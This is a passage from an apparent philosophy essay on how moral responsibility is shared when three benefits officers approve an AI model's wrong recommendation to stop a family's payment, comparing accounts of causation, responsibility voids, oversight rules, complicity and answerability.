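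Still, Beckers's ranking doesn't fully explain why staying out of a harm matters when it helps nobody. On Parfit's later view, an officer who signs last has no reason to refuse. Braham and van Hees, and Beckers, give her one, but it concerns her own record, not the family. People who think that morality is only about what happens to the family will call this keeping her hands clean. The best answer to them is probably Two Snipers, where almost everyone would say that Sniper 1 killed a man and shouldn't have, even though they know the man would have died anyway.

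### How responsible each officer is

Braham and van Hees's account determines whether a person bears *some* responsibility, but not how much. Chockler and Halpern offer a measure of degree in *Responsibility and Blame*. If an act is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone.

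In an 11–0 majority vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters is decisive and has a degree of 1. In the case of the three officers, A's approval would have been decisive if C alone had refused, so A's degree is 1/2, and so are B's and C's. The officers' degrees add up to one and a half, so these numbers aren't shares of a whole.

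A's degree of responsibility depends on which changes we allow. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern describes one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one. The small voter still has a degree of 1/2 if the large one could have split his votes, because that would be just one change. If we allowed only realistic changes, and B and C never refuse anything, no permitted change would make A decisive, so her degree would be zero and "they would have approved anyway" would again be a complete defence.

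Chockler and Halpern distinguish this measure from the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The following table applies three measures to A's approval of a wrong recommendation. Her two colleagues each catch nine errors in ten in the first row and one in ten in the second. In the third row, she knows that both will approve.

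| A's colleagues | Rise in the chance that the payment stops | Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame | Rise in the chance that A is a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.18 | 0.185 | 0.19 |
| Careless | 0.18 | 0.585 | 0.99 |
| Certain to approve | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rise in the chance of harm is the same in the first two rows, because A's vote matters only if her colleagues disagree, which is equally likely in both. But the two cases clearly differ morally, because an officer with careful colleagues can reasonably hope that they will catch what she misses, while one with careless colleagues knows that a wrong recommendation will almost certainly go through. The right-hand column reflects this difference by showing the gap in avoidance potential between approving and refusing.

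Beckers proposes a measure of the degree of responsibility. In A's case, it equals the left-hand figure plus the right-hand figure multiplied by a weight for how much causing a harm matters in itself. Beckers doesn't say what that weight should be. If it is zero, an officer who knows that her colleagues approve everything bears no responsibility.

None of these figures measures how much blame, in the ordinary sense, an officer deserves. Chockler and Halpern say they left out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter morally. Their measure gives the same result for an officer who approved out of spite as for one who approved to keep her job.

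They also suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for the system's working properly, the system can survive the failure of any one of them. This helps explain A's 1/2, which means that the mistake would still have happened if one officer had done her job. If the agency added a fourth officer who also didn't read the files and approved everything, but still required only two approvals, each officer's degree would fall to 1/3. It's hard to believe that A would deserve less blame because of this hire.

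### Full responsibility for each

Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, agrees with Miller that people who kill someone together don't each bear only a fraction of the responsibility. Otherwise a gang of ten men who deliberately beat someone to death could have made themselves almost innocent by inviting a million others to join in. Ludwig concludes that each is as responsible as if he had killed the man alone.

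Each man is to blame because he intends the victim to die and counts on the others' blows, as a lone gunman counts on his gun working and on having enough light to see. Ludwig thinks this holds even if nine men's blows would have been enough. If a gunman called Two-Gun Pete shoots his victim with both guns at once, nobody excuses him because one gun would have been enough.

Ludwig's aquarium example fits the officers better than the gang does, because the officers didn't intend to harm anyone. An aquarium pays a dollar for each bucket of water poured into a tank. Ten men carry buckets independently, and each can see that a toddler has fallen in and will drown when the tank is full. None of them wants the child to die, but Ludwig holds each fully responsible for the death, because each foresaw it and has a duty not to harm people, whether intentionally or not. Ludwig extends this to people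 who *should* have foreseen the harm, which could include an officer who approved a file without opening it.

A can be "fully responsible" and still deserve only mild blame, because Ludwig compares her with an officer who made the same decision alone, not with one who set out to ruin a family. If the lone officer would deserve only mild blame for missing the error, so would A. The involvement of other people doesn't reduce her blame.

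The comparison is less convincing where colleagues were supposed to be a safeguard. Dropping a hammer from scaffolding is less reckless over a strong net than over an open pavement, even if the net turns out to have a hole. Similarly, an officer who reasonably trusted B and C to catch her mistakes took a smaller risk than a lone officer would have. Ludwig could accept this by treating reliable colleagues, like the net, as part of the background. But his conclusion applies fully to an officer who knew that B and C approved everything, because she had no such safeguard.

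Ludwig makes an exception for harms that are the sum of separate smaller ones. If an armoured car spills its money and twenty bystanders each take $1,000, each is responsible for only $1,000 of the $20,000. One family's lost payment is more like the drowning, since no officer stopped a third of it. But the losses of a thousand families are a thousand separate harms. If a different panel reviewed each file, A is fully responsible for the loss in the file she signed but not for the other 999. If the same three officers signed every file, each of them is fully responsible for all thousand losses.

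## Approval rules and the risk that no one is responsible

Under the two-of-three rule, officer A cannot save the family's payment by herself. The agency chose that rule, and another rule would have given her more power or less. Some rules can produce a responsibility void, an outcome for which no participant is responsible.

### A decision that every officer opposed

Suppose the agency stops asking the officers whether to end the payment and instead asks them to vote on three findings: that the income record belongs to this family, that the income is above the limit, and that the income is regular. The software ends the payment if a majority accepts each finding. Each officer rejects a different one.

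| | Record is the family's | Income is above the limit | Income is regular | Officer's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Continue |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Continue |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continue |

Every finding passes by two votes to one, so the software stops a payment that all three officers wanted to continue. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit concludes that none of the members is responsible for such a result, because all of them opposed it. He would hold the group responsible instead, to avoid what he calls a "deficit in the accounting books".

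If A had also voted against the finding about the limit, the finding would have failed and the family would have kept its money. B and C could each have done something similar. So the officers can't claim they were powerless, only that they could have saved the payment only by recording a finding they believed to be false.

Braham and van Hees don't accept this excuse. An officer who wants to avoid contributing to the loss does best to reject all three findings, whatever she thinks of each one. If such strategic voting is a reasonable option, all three officers had a better alternative and all three are responsible. Braham and van Hees call Pettit's void a *normative* void, because it exists only if some moral rule forbids people to vote that way.

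Strategic voting may be acceptable in a committee that is bargaining over a result, but it is harder to demand of an official whose job is to record facts. An appeals officer may rely on A's findings, and so may anyone who uses them to test the model. *Deliberative Democracy and Discursive Dilemma* describes an ideal, shared by many theorists, in which members deliberate about their common concerns before they vote. A strategic voter could deliberate in good faith and then have to vote against her own conclusions.

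A also reviews the file separately and can't tell when a false vote is needed, so she would have to reject all three findings whenever she rejected one. If every officer did this, the procedure would become a majority vote on whether to stop the payment, which the agency could have adopted openly. It seems fairer to expect A to write on the file that she would continue the payment, and to expect the form's designer to have asked her.

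That doesn't clear B and C. If stopping the payment was wrong, at least one finding was false, and two officers accepted it. Suppose the file contains a letter showing that the income belongs to somebody else. Then A was right about the record, and B and C could have prevented the payment from being stopped by reading the letter and voting honestly. Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, argues more generally that these voting paradoxes leave no deficit in responsibility for a group to make up. Pettit's case is stronger when the findings are matters of judgement on which careful officers may disagree, such as whether a family can reasonably be expected to cope.

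### Voids without any conflict of conscience

Strategic voting doesn't remove every responsibility void. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who have agreed to meet but forgotten to say where. Each must choose between Grand Central Station and Café Central, and each thinks the other equally likely to go to either. They choose differently and miss each other. Neither could have made this less likely by choosing the other place, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

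Something similar could happen at the agency. Two officers who cannot confer each choose which of two queues of urgent appeals to work on. Both choose the same queue, so the families in the other one wait another week without money. Whoever stopped the officers from conferring may be to blame, even if the officers are not. The paper's account covers only the people whose choices it includes, so if no one appears responsible, we may just have left out a manager.

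Mistaken beliefs can also produce voids. Suppose a normally reliable supervisor tells each officer that the other two have already refused, and all three then approve to clear the file. Each was justifiably certain that her approval would have no effect, so she had no reason to think that refusing would make her less likely to contribute to the harm. Braham and van Hees call this an *epistemic* void and think the circumstances it requires are too peculiar to worry about in committees. Again, the supervisor would have to answer for misinforming the officers.

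### Responsible for different things

Even when somebody is responsible, different people may be responsible for different parts of what happened. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation and illustrate it with an economics department choosing between three candidates. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. Each candidate gets the same number of votes, and the chair, who voted for Ben, breaks the tie in Ben's favour.

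The member who voted for Alice helped create the tie. Because she could have voted for Charlie, she is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for the new hire's field. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

The benefits agency would face the same problem if its officers could stop a payment, halve it or continue it. Suppose A votes to stop it, B to halve it and C to continue it, and A has the deciding vote in a tie. The payment stops. On this account, B shares responsibility for the family losing money, but C doesn't. C does share responsibility for the lack of a compromise, because she could have voted to halve the payment. This result is uncomfortable because C was the only officer who tried to protect the family's whole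 income.

Braham and van Hees find the same pattern in the 2000 American presidential election. People who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire were partly responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have voted for Al Gore. Most of them were far from Bush politically, so they were partly responsible for an outcome that didn't match their values.

### The 2018 theorem

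In 2018, Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure that can never produce a void or fragmentation must have a dictator, someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. So if several people really share a decision, some combination of their choices must leave nobody responsible for some feature of the result, or make different people responsible for different features.

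The theorem covers only decisions with at least three possible outcomes. The original three-reviewer case has two, since the payment either stops or continues. In that case, the two-of-three rule avoids both problems without a dictator. If no approver was certain that both colleagues would refuse, everyone who approved is responsible for the stopped payment, and anyone who refused is not responsible for anything.

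Braham and van Hees also assume that only individuals can be responsible, that these individuals know how the procedure works, and that all their options are reasonable. They make the more technical assumption that the choice most likely to make a person a cause of some feature is also the one least likely to make her a cause of its absence.

The most questionable assumption is that any set of outcomes counts as a feature for which somebody should be responsible, even a trivial one such as the successful candidate being bald. Braham and van Hees reply that their proof doesn't need every feature, so the voids are unlikely to concern only trivial ones, though they leave open which features it does need.

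The theorem guarantees only that *some* way of using the procedure would produce a void or fragmentation. It doesn't show that either will be common. In one of the paper's examples, nobody is a dictator, and everyone chooses the same option and expects the others to do so. All of them are then responsible for exactly the same things.

Braham and van Hees still reject dictators because concentrated power is dangerous. They would rather accept fragmented responsibility than responsibility voids, although fragmentation makes it harder for outsiders to see who should answer for what and can leave members who had an equal say with unequal responsibility.

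### Decisions taken in sequence

Pavel Naumov, Jia Tao and colleagues study similar problems with a stricter definition. They count a person as responsible for a harm only if at some point she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, whatever anyone else did. They base this on the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, which Frankfurt attacked with his story of Jones and Black.

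Under the strict definition, none of the three officers is responsible, because none could guarantee that the payment would continue when the other two might approve. Each officer therefore has a complete defence in the fact that refusing would not have been enough. Braham and van Hees hold all three responsible because each could have avoided contributing.

Changing the order of decisions can reduce such gaps. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, imagine two factories on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. Each factory has 20 kg. If they choose at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, so nobody is responsible for their death. If factory B chooses after seeing what A did, B is responsible if it pollutes when A did not. But if A pollutes, the fish die whatever B does, and nobody is responsible.

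A dumped more than enough poison to kill the fish, so it is hard to accept that A bears no responsibility. Jiang and Naumov deal with this by introducing *second-order* responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. If A had not polluted, B would have been responsible for any deaths that followed, but A removed that possibility by polluting.

The following table applies these ideas to the three officers, who sign in the order A, B, C. Each officer sees the earlier votes, and the agency counts the votes at the end. The payment stops in every row.

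| A, B, C | Could have guaranteed that it continued | Second-order responsible | Contributed and could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, approve, approve | Nobody | A and B | A, B and C |
| Approve, approve, refuse | Nobody | A and B | A and B |
| Approve, refuse, approve | C | No gap to answer for | A and C |
| Refuse, approve, approve | B and C | No gap to answer for | B and C |

When A and B both approve, C can no longer save the payment. Neither A nor B could have guaranteed the payment by refusing, since the officers after them might have approved. But if either had refused, any later decision to stop the payment would have involved someone who could have prevented it alone. In the third row, A escapes responsibility at every level, even though she gave one of the only two approvals. The last column gives a more believable answer.

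If responsibility for a gap can itself have a gap, we can define third-order responsibility, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n people each act once, in a known sequence, somebody has responsibility of order n or lower.

Higher-order responsibility describes managers better than approvers. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one; otherwise, the chair is second-order responsible. An official who sets up a panel on which nobody can block a mistake is in much the same position as a chair who assigns no reviewer. But the family's complaint is that A and B helped to stop the payment, not merely that they left nobody to blame for it.

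### Gaps, shared responsibility and vetoes

A procedure can also make several people responsible at once. Naumov and his colleagues call this diffusion and usually treat it as a fault, because each person may leave the problem to the others or blame them afterwards. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) give the example of a bill that Congress passes and the president vetoes, after which Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, the president by signing it or Congress by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure.

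Naumov and Tao consider procedures in which people act in turn and know what has already happened. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that it always reaches a point where one person can settle the matter either way. With only two participants, one of them must have that power from the start. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives the related result that a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

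Naumov and Tao mention a majority vote by paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without a dictator, but their theorem doesn't cover it because the voters act at the same time. By their definition, a ballot of three or more people avoids diffusion only because no voter can guarantee a result, so nobody is responsible, which is little better for the family than diffusion.

These theorems also concern responsibility for *either* answer. An agency that is mainly worried about wrongly stopping payments doesn't need an elected dictator, because it can require every officer to approve stopping a payment. Each officer can then guarantee that the payment continues, and if it stops, each is responsible under both the strict definition and Braham and van Hees's.

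The reverse rule, under which a harm is prevented only if everyone agrees to prevent it, can leave no one responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have guaranteed his survival, so neither is responsible on the strict definition. This responsibility gap remains even if one decides before the other. An agency would create the same gap by stopping payments automatically unless two officers both objected.

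The more recent *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) treats shared responsibility as a safeguard. It defines a procedure as having *k*-oversight if at least *k* participants are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, one careless or malicious participant can't cause the harm alone, because another can still prevent it. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions achieves *k*-oversight, so does one among just *k* participants.

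Adding a reviewer can make it easier for a mistake to get through. If officers A and B must both approve, either can save the payment, so the agency has two-oversight. If the agency adds C but still requires only two approvals, no officer can save the payment alone, so the agency has no oversight in this sense.

The participants in Mohsen and Naumov's examples include AI agents. If we counted the benefits model as a participant, it would be responsible for every wrongly stopped payment, because it could have recommended continuing the payment. This would formally close the gap, but the family would have nobody to question. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

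### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a much broader claim. They argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be legitimate, and that more audits or oversight boards won't help unless they reduce that autonomy. They require any legitimate division to satisfy four axioms:

1. *Attributability.* A participant bears responsibility only if her action affected the probability of the outcome.
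2. *Foreseeability bound.* Her share of responsibility can't exceed the probability that she could have assigned to the outcome when she acted.
3. *Non-vacuity.* At least one participant has a share above some minimum.
4. *Completeness.* The shares add up to exactly one.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents form a feedback loop, such as when a doctor acts on a model's advice and the model adjusts to what the doctor did. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two scores between zero and one: how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The more autonomous the agents are, the less anyone in the loop can predict the results.

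Suppose that the smallest loop has three members and each AI agent in it has an autonomy of at least 0.7. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that there are then outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 0.3. The foreseeability bound limits each member's share of responsibility to 0.3, so the three shares add up to at most 0.9. Completeness requires them to add up to one, but at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to no one. In general, the contradiction arises when autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop.

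Attributability rules out assigning any of the responsibility to people outside the loop, and the foreseeability bound then contradicts completeness. This proof does not use non-vacuity. Completeness is the axiom to question because it treats responsibility as something to divide up, and Miller's and Ludwig's examples of joint killings count against that view.

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by appealing to the NESS test, but that test identifies causes without dividing responsibility into shares. They also point out that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm. This seems to count against completeness, since the courts hold people liable without dividing the harm between them. They show that lowering the required total only moves the threshold, but that still assumes there is a total to reach.

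The foreseeability bound is also doubtful. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at someone and kills them. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so under this bound his share of responsibility can't exceed a sixth, and there is nobody else to bear the rest. The axioms therefore conflict even in a case with no AI and no feedback loop, which suggests that the problem is with the axioms more than with autonomous machines.

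Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found the predicted threshold in every case. They acknowledge that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

The theorem doesn't apply to the agency as described so far, because the officers review the model's output but their votes don't affect the model. If the agency let the model adjust to each officer's approvals, the two would form a loop, and the threshold would be 0.5. Even then, a family could reject completeness and hold every careless officer fully responsible.

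### Sequential, joint and single approval

Sequential sign-off makes it easier to say who could have prevented a mistake, but only if the later officers can still prevent it. Under the two-of-three rule, C's signature has no effect once A and B have approved. The agency could give the last officer a veto, which would make her responsible for every wrongly stopped payment even on the strict definition. But she would see her colleagues' approvals before deciding, and might reasonably treat them as evidence that the file was sound.

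Joint sign-off works best when every signature is necessary, as in the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification. Either person can block the action, and neither can say that the other would have gone ahead anyway. Requiring unanimity on each finding also removes the discursive dilemma, because one officer's doubt about the income record is enough to keep the payment going. However, this also means that one overcautious officer can keep incorrect payments going.

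A single named approver avoids voids, fragmentation and diffusion, at least in theory. If she can decide every case either way, she is a dictator in the sense of the 2018 theorem. An officer who can only accept or reject the model's recommendations has less power, because she can't stop a payment that the model didn't flag. She can still prevent every wrongful stop.

None of these theorems includes the time she has to read the file. Braham and van Hees assume that people know what they are deciding, and the strict definition depends only on whether some option would have prevented the harm. If she has four minutes and a screen that shows only a score, naming her would close the gap in the formal model and give the agency someone to blame for a mistake she had no fair chance of finding.

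## Complicity and answerability without fault

Braham and van Hees hold officer A responsible for the family's loss only if her approval helped to cause it and she had a reasonable alternative. Two other accounts each drop one of these requirements. Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form, whether or not her own act changed anything. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener still requires a person to have caused the harm, but thinks she may have to answer for it even if she did nothing wrong. Kutz's view might cover an officer whose signature had no effect, and Kiener's might cover one who read the file carefully and still missed the mistake.

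### Taking part in what a group does

Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the firestorm would have killed just as many people without any one of them, so an airman could truthfully tell a survivor that he had made no difference. But *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that Kutz thinks the airman has a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not. He should feel regret, examine what he did, and perhaps support peace with Germany after the war. Something would be wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what had happened because he hadn't affected the number of dead.

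Kutz therefore rejects the common-sense principles that people are accountable only for harms to which they made a difference and only for events they could control. He replaces them with a principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, that begins "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate". It covers both the wrongs the others do and the harms they cause.

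To participate intentionally, a person must intend to do her part in something a group is doing. Suppose two friends plan a picnic, and one buys the wine while the other buys the cheese. Each makes her purchase as her part of the picnic, and each can say "we had a picnic". Kutz thinks each airman can say "we bombed Dresden" in the same way. This intention establishes only that a person is accountable in *some* form. How others should respond depends on their relation to him and on his position in the group, so an airman need not deserve the same treatment as the commander who planned the raid.

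So Kutz can accept A's claim that her refusal would have changed nothing. If A meant to do her part in stopping the payment, she, B and C stopped it together.

### Petersson's reply

The philosopher Björn Petersson thinks Kutz draws the wrong conclusion from Dresden. The example shows that an airman can be responsible without having made a difference to whether the firestorm happened. To conclude that he can be responsible without having *caused* it, we also have to assume that every cause makes a difference, which is the assumption behind the but-for test. If we reject that assumption, the airman can be one of the causes of a firestorm he couldn't have prevented. If we keep it, we can describe the outcome more precisely. Without his bombs, Dresden would have burned in a slightly different pattern or at slightly different times, so he made a difference to how it burned.

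The second option is less helpful for the officers. If A had refused, the payment would have stopped at the same moment, and only the record of the votes would have differed. But all three approvals are already causes under the NESS test, so Petersson is right that cases like this don't require giving up causation.

He also points out that Kutz's account leaves some people out. Fishermen off Newfoundland caught so many cod that the stock collapsed, and it would have collapsed even with one trawler fewer. Each fisherman was earning a living, not taking part in a joint project. If unnecessary contributions aren't causes, and people who didn't cause a harm are responsible only if they took part in a joint project, then no fisherman is responsible for the collapse.

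The same could happen with officials. Suppose two officials at different agencies, who have never heard of each other, each carelessly write to a bank that a family has no income. Either letter alone would have made the bank call in the family's loan. Kutz could add a separate principle for such cases, under which an unnecessary contribution can be a cause. But that principle would also apply to the airmen, so he would no longer need to drop causation to hold them responsible.

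In Petersson's last example, a blind young neo-Nazi joins a demonstration wearing what he believes are swastikas. His mother has secretly replaced them with harmless symbols, and the sight of him makes the demonstration less violent than it would have been. Petersson would blame him for trying to contribute to the violence, but not for the violence that occurred. Similarly, an officer might mean to approve a recommendation to stop a family's payment but click "refuse" by mistake, and B and C then approve it. She intended to do what they did, but it would be odd to tell the family that she helped to stop their payment.

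Petersson thinks blame is meant to make people recognise that their choices led to something bad, so it makes little sense to blame people whose choices had no connection with what happened. *Complicity* (2017) takes a position between his and Kutz's. It argues that a causal account can handle the standard cases of complicity in criminal law, but that some people are responsible for what others do because of how their agency relates to the others'.

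### A joint project, or only a job

A might deny intending to take part in any joint project, saying she was only doing her job. Kutz discusses two people who could say the same. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they also go into land mines. The other, Miriam, is a pacifist who works in a university laboratory. The Defense Department funds her research, and the military will probably use it for weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so we must attribute to her an intention to contribute to it.

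Pauer-Studer objects that this makes complicity depend too much on psychology. Some people deceive themselves so well that they can separate their work from its results without discomfort. We also have to decide how to describe what a person intended. A intended to approve a file, clear her queue and help the agency pay the right people, but not to take money from a family entitled to it. People facing blame tend to choose the description that suits them, and an organisation that divides its work into small tasks gives them many descriptions to choose from.

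The engineer's case suggests how to choose between these descriptions. He may not want anyone to make land mines, but he keeps designing his modules even though he has reason to believe they go into them. If he had no idea how the company used his work, we would be much less inclined to call him complicit. By this standard, A isn't complicit if she approves one wrong recommendation from a model she has good reason to trust. But if she has spent a year watching families win their appeals, she knows that the agency regularly stops payments to people who are entitled to them, and that she is helping it do so.

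Other philosophers would broaden Kutz's principle so that anyone who *knowingly* takes part in a collective harm can be to blame for it. The broader principle is easier to apply to officials, because we only need to find out what A knew, not what she wanted.

### Whether a role can replace an intention

Pauer-Studer suggests comparing how people describe their jobs with what their institutions actually allow them to do. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS courts during the Second World War. Morgen investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in concentration camps, arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz, and persuaded a court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. He did not intend to help with the mass murder of Jews and was deeply shocked when he discovered it, so Kutz's principle doesn't easily apply to him.

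After the war, Morgen presented himself as a judge who had fought for justice. Pauer-Studer argues that this description was incoherent because a judge's work has to aim at justice, and the SS courts, under Heinrich Himmler's ultimate authority, made justice impossible. Morgen was complicit because he stayed in his post and could not coherently claim the professional role that would have cleared him.

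We can examine an approver's defence in the same way, though a benefits agency is nothing like the SS. Suppose A says that she was a reviewer and did what reviewers do. A reviewer has to be able to find mistakes, and A couldn't, because she had four minutes and a screen that showed only a score. She therefore can't clear herself by saying that she reviewed the file. She could say instead that she only pressed the button, which is coherent but amounts to admitting that nobody checked the decision.

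This shows that A's defence fails, but it does not by itself show that she did wrong. Pauer-Studer herself does not call everyone who works in a harmful organisation complicit, because some people stay to subvert it. We would still need to know what A did about her situation, such as whether she told anyone that four minutes was too short.

Another proposal is to consider the purpose that a person's role serves in the group, along with her intentions and her causal contribution. A's official role is to catch mistakes, but its actual purpose may be to let the agency tell families that a human made the decision. If so, A serves that purpose whether or not she intends to. She might not know this at all, so her function can't make her blameworthy by itself. We learn more from it about the managers who designed the role, and about what an experienced officer should have noticed.

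### Signatures that have no effect

Kutz's account matters most when an approval contributes nothing, as when the software ignores the officers' signatures. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) discusses a real case that is similar in some ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US government lawyers wrote memoranda arguing that laws against torture did not protect large categories of detainees. Kutz thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign off. Some of the interrogations may have preceded the memoranda. He still considers the lawyers morally tainted by the torture, and argues that the law should be able to treat people like them as accomplices.

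Kutz points out that criminal law already does this in other cases. Someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools can be an accomplice even if the burglar never uses them. It is enough that the help *could* have made a difference. Kutz accepts that causation helps explain why we hold accomplices liable in general, but he doesn't accept that we must find it in every case.

Even this weaker requirement excludes A if the software ignores her signature, because her approval could not have been needed in any circumstances, whereas the burglar might have needed the spare tools. Her signature is more like the memoranda in that they gave officials political cover and a possible defence in court. If the agency answers the family's complaint by pointing out that three officers approved the decision, A has helped it defend what it did. Kutz thinks there may be a limited justification for holding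 people liable when they ratify a wrong afterwards.

What A believed also matters. If she thought her signature affected the decision, she tried to take part in stopping the payment and was as careless as an officer whose signature did affect it, although Petersson would not blame her for the loss itself. If she knew it had no effect, she can't have meant to help stop the payment, but she knowingly signed a false record that somebody had reviewed the file. The family could reasonably blame her for that without any theory of complicity.

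### Kiener's lorry driver

Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this *strict* answerability because it applies even if she did everything the duty required. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to ask the driver about his part in the accident, and that he has to answer them even if they already know he drove carefully, because they are entitled to hear it from him. His answer might only be that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

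David Shoemaker, who ties answerability to a person's judgement, says the driver is not answerable, because he doesn't endorse any reason for hitting the child and has no reason to drive differently in future.

Kiener supports his view by adapting an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. The argument runs as follows:

1. If we don't do what we have reason to do, the reason still applies to us and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who should have taken his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. This is true even if he had a good excuse for not going.
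2. The driver had a duty to guard against running people over. He took every precaution, but his precautions failed to achieve their aim.
3. He should therefore do the next best thing. He can't simply call the death bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would be disrespectful to the parents and would harm them further.
4. By answering to the parents, he acknowledges his connection with them and their right to make demands of him, and assures them that he cares about other people's safety. This is at least part of the next best thing.

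The second step is the most doubtful. Gardner was writing about reasons that people *fail* to conform to, whereas the driver took care, as his duty required. Kiener replies that the driver still failed in another sense, because his precautions didn't achieve their purpose. A simpler argument might be that the driver failed to conform to his reason not to kill a child. But everybody has that reason, so this argument wouldn't explain why answerability requires a special duty to guard against harm. Kiener claims to offer the best explanation of what we expect from people like the driver, not a conclusive proof.

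The parents would have more to complain about if the driver said nothing to them than if a passer-by said nothing. This is a good reason to think that the driver owes them something that others don't. A sceptic could say that the driver should speak to them out of kindness, but a passer-by could also be kind to them, so kindness alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Suppose A reads a file carefully and approves a recommendation whose error she couldn't have detected. She is in much the same position as the driver. It would be unfair to blame her, but the family can ask her what she looked at and why she agreed. "The model chose" is a poor answer, because it leaves out her own part in the decision. In Kiener's view, though, she doesn't need to understand how the model works, because answering for a harm doesn't require a detailed explanation of how it came about.

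### Which causes count

Kiener discusses three ways several people might be involved in a harm. His examples feature Carol, who develops software for a self-driving vehicle, and Dan, who owns or operates it.

- Each does something that would have been enough to cause a crash without the other. Both are answerable.
- A fault in Dan's settings makes the vehicle speed up. If it hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done so. Only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system did not cause anything.
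- Carol's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and Dan has bought tyres with poor grip on wet roads. The vehicle crashes only because both things happen on the same day. Both are answerable.

The three-reviewer case doesn't fit any of these descriptions. A's approval was neither sufficient nor necessary to stop the payment. Kiener requires only that a person contribute causally to the harm, but his examples don't explain why A's approval counts as a contribution. If he used the but-for test, none of the officers would be answerable. He needs something like the NESS test, under which all three contribute. That test also matches his view of backups, such as the midnight rule.

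The clerk who first set up the family's payment also meets the NESS test, but Kiener can exclude her because her job gave her no duty to guard against payments being wrongly stopped. The officers, their managers and the model's developers had that duty.

On Kiener's view, a person is either answerable or not, but someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and it may be right to ask her first. It isn't always clear who contributed more. Kiener cites the philosopher Sara Bernstein, who compares two assassins whose bullets would each have been fatal with two assassins whose bullets were both needed. The first two contribute more if causing a death means transferring energy to the victim, but less if it means making a difference to whether he dies.

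The following table compares Kutz's and Kiener's accounts in four versions of A's case. In all of them, B and C approve and the family loses its payment.

| What A does | Accountable on Kutz's principle | Strictly answerable for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading, knowing that the model is often wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Reads carefully but can't detect the error | Doubtful, because she had no reason to think she was taking part in a wrong | Yes |
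| Signs, but the software ignores all the signatures | Yes, if she meant to take part | No |
| Means to approve but clicks "refuse" by mistake | Yes | No |

### Too many people to answer

Kiener expects many people to be answerable after a crash involving a self-driving vehicle. Software engineers should have built in safeguards, testers should have tried unusual situations, and designers should have made the warnings clear. Regulatory staff, safety consultants, executives and users had duties too. He therefore rejects Matthias's conclusion that there may be nobody responsible for what a learning machine does, and thinks the problem is instead an abundance of responsible people.

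He argues that this creates a dilemma, because there are too many people to hold all of them answerable in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

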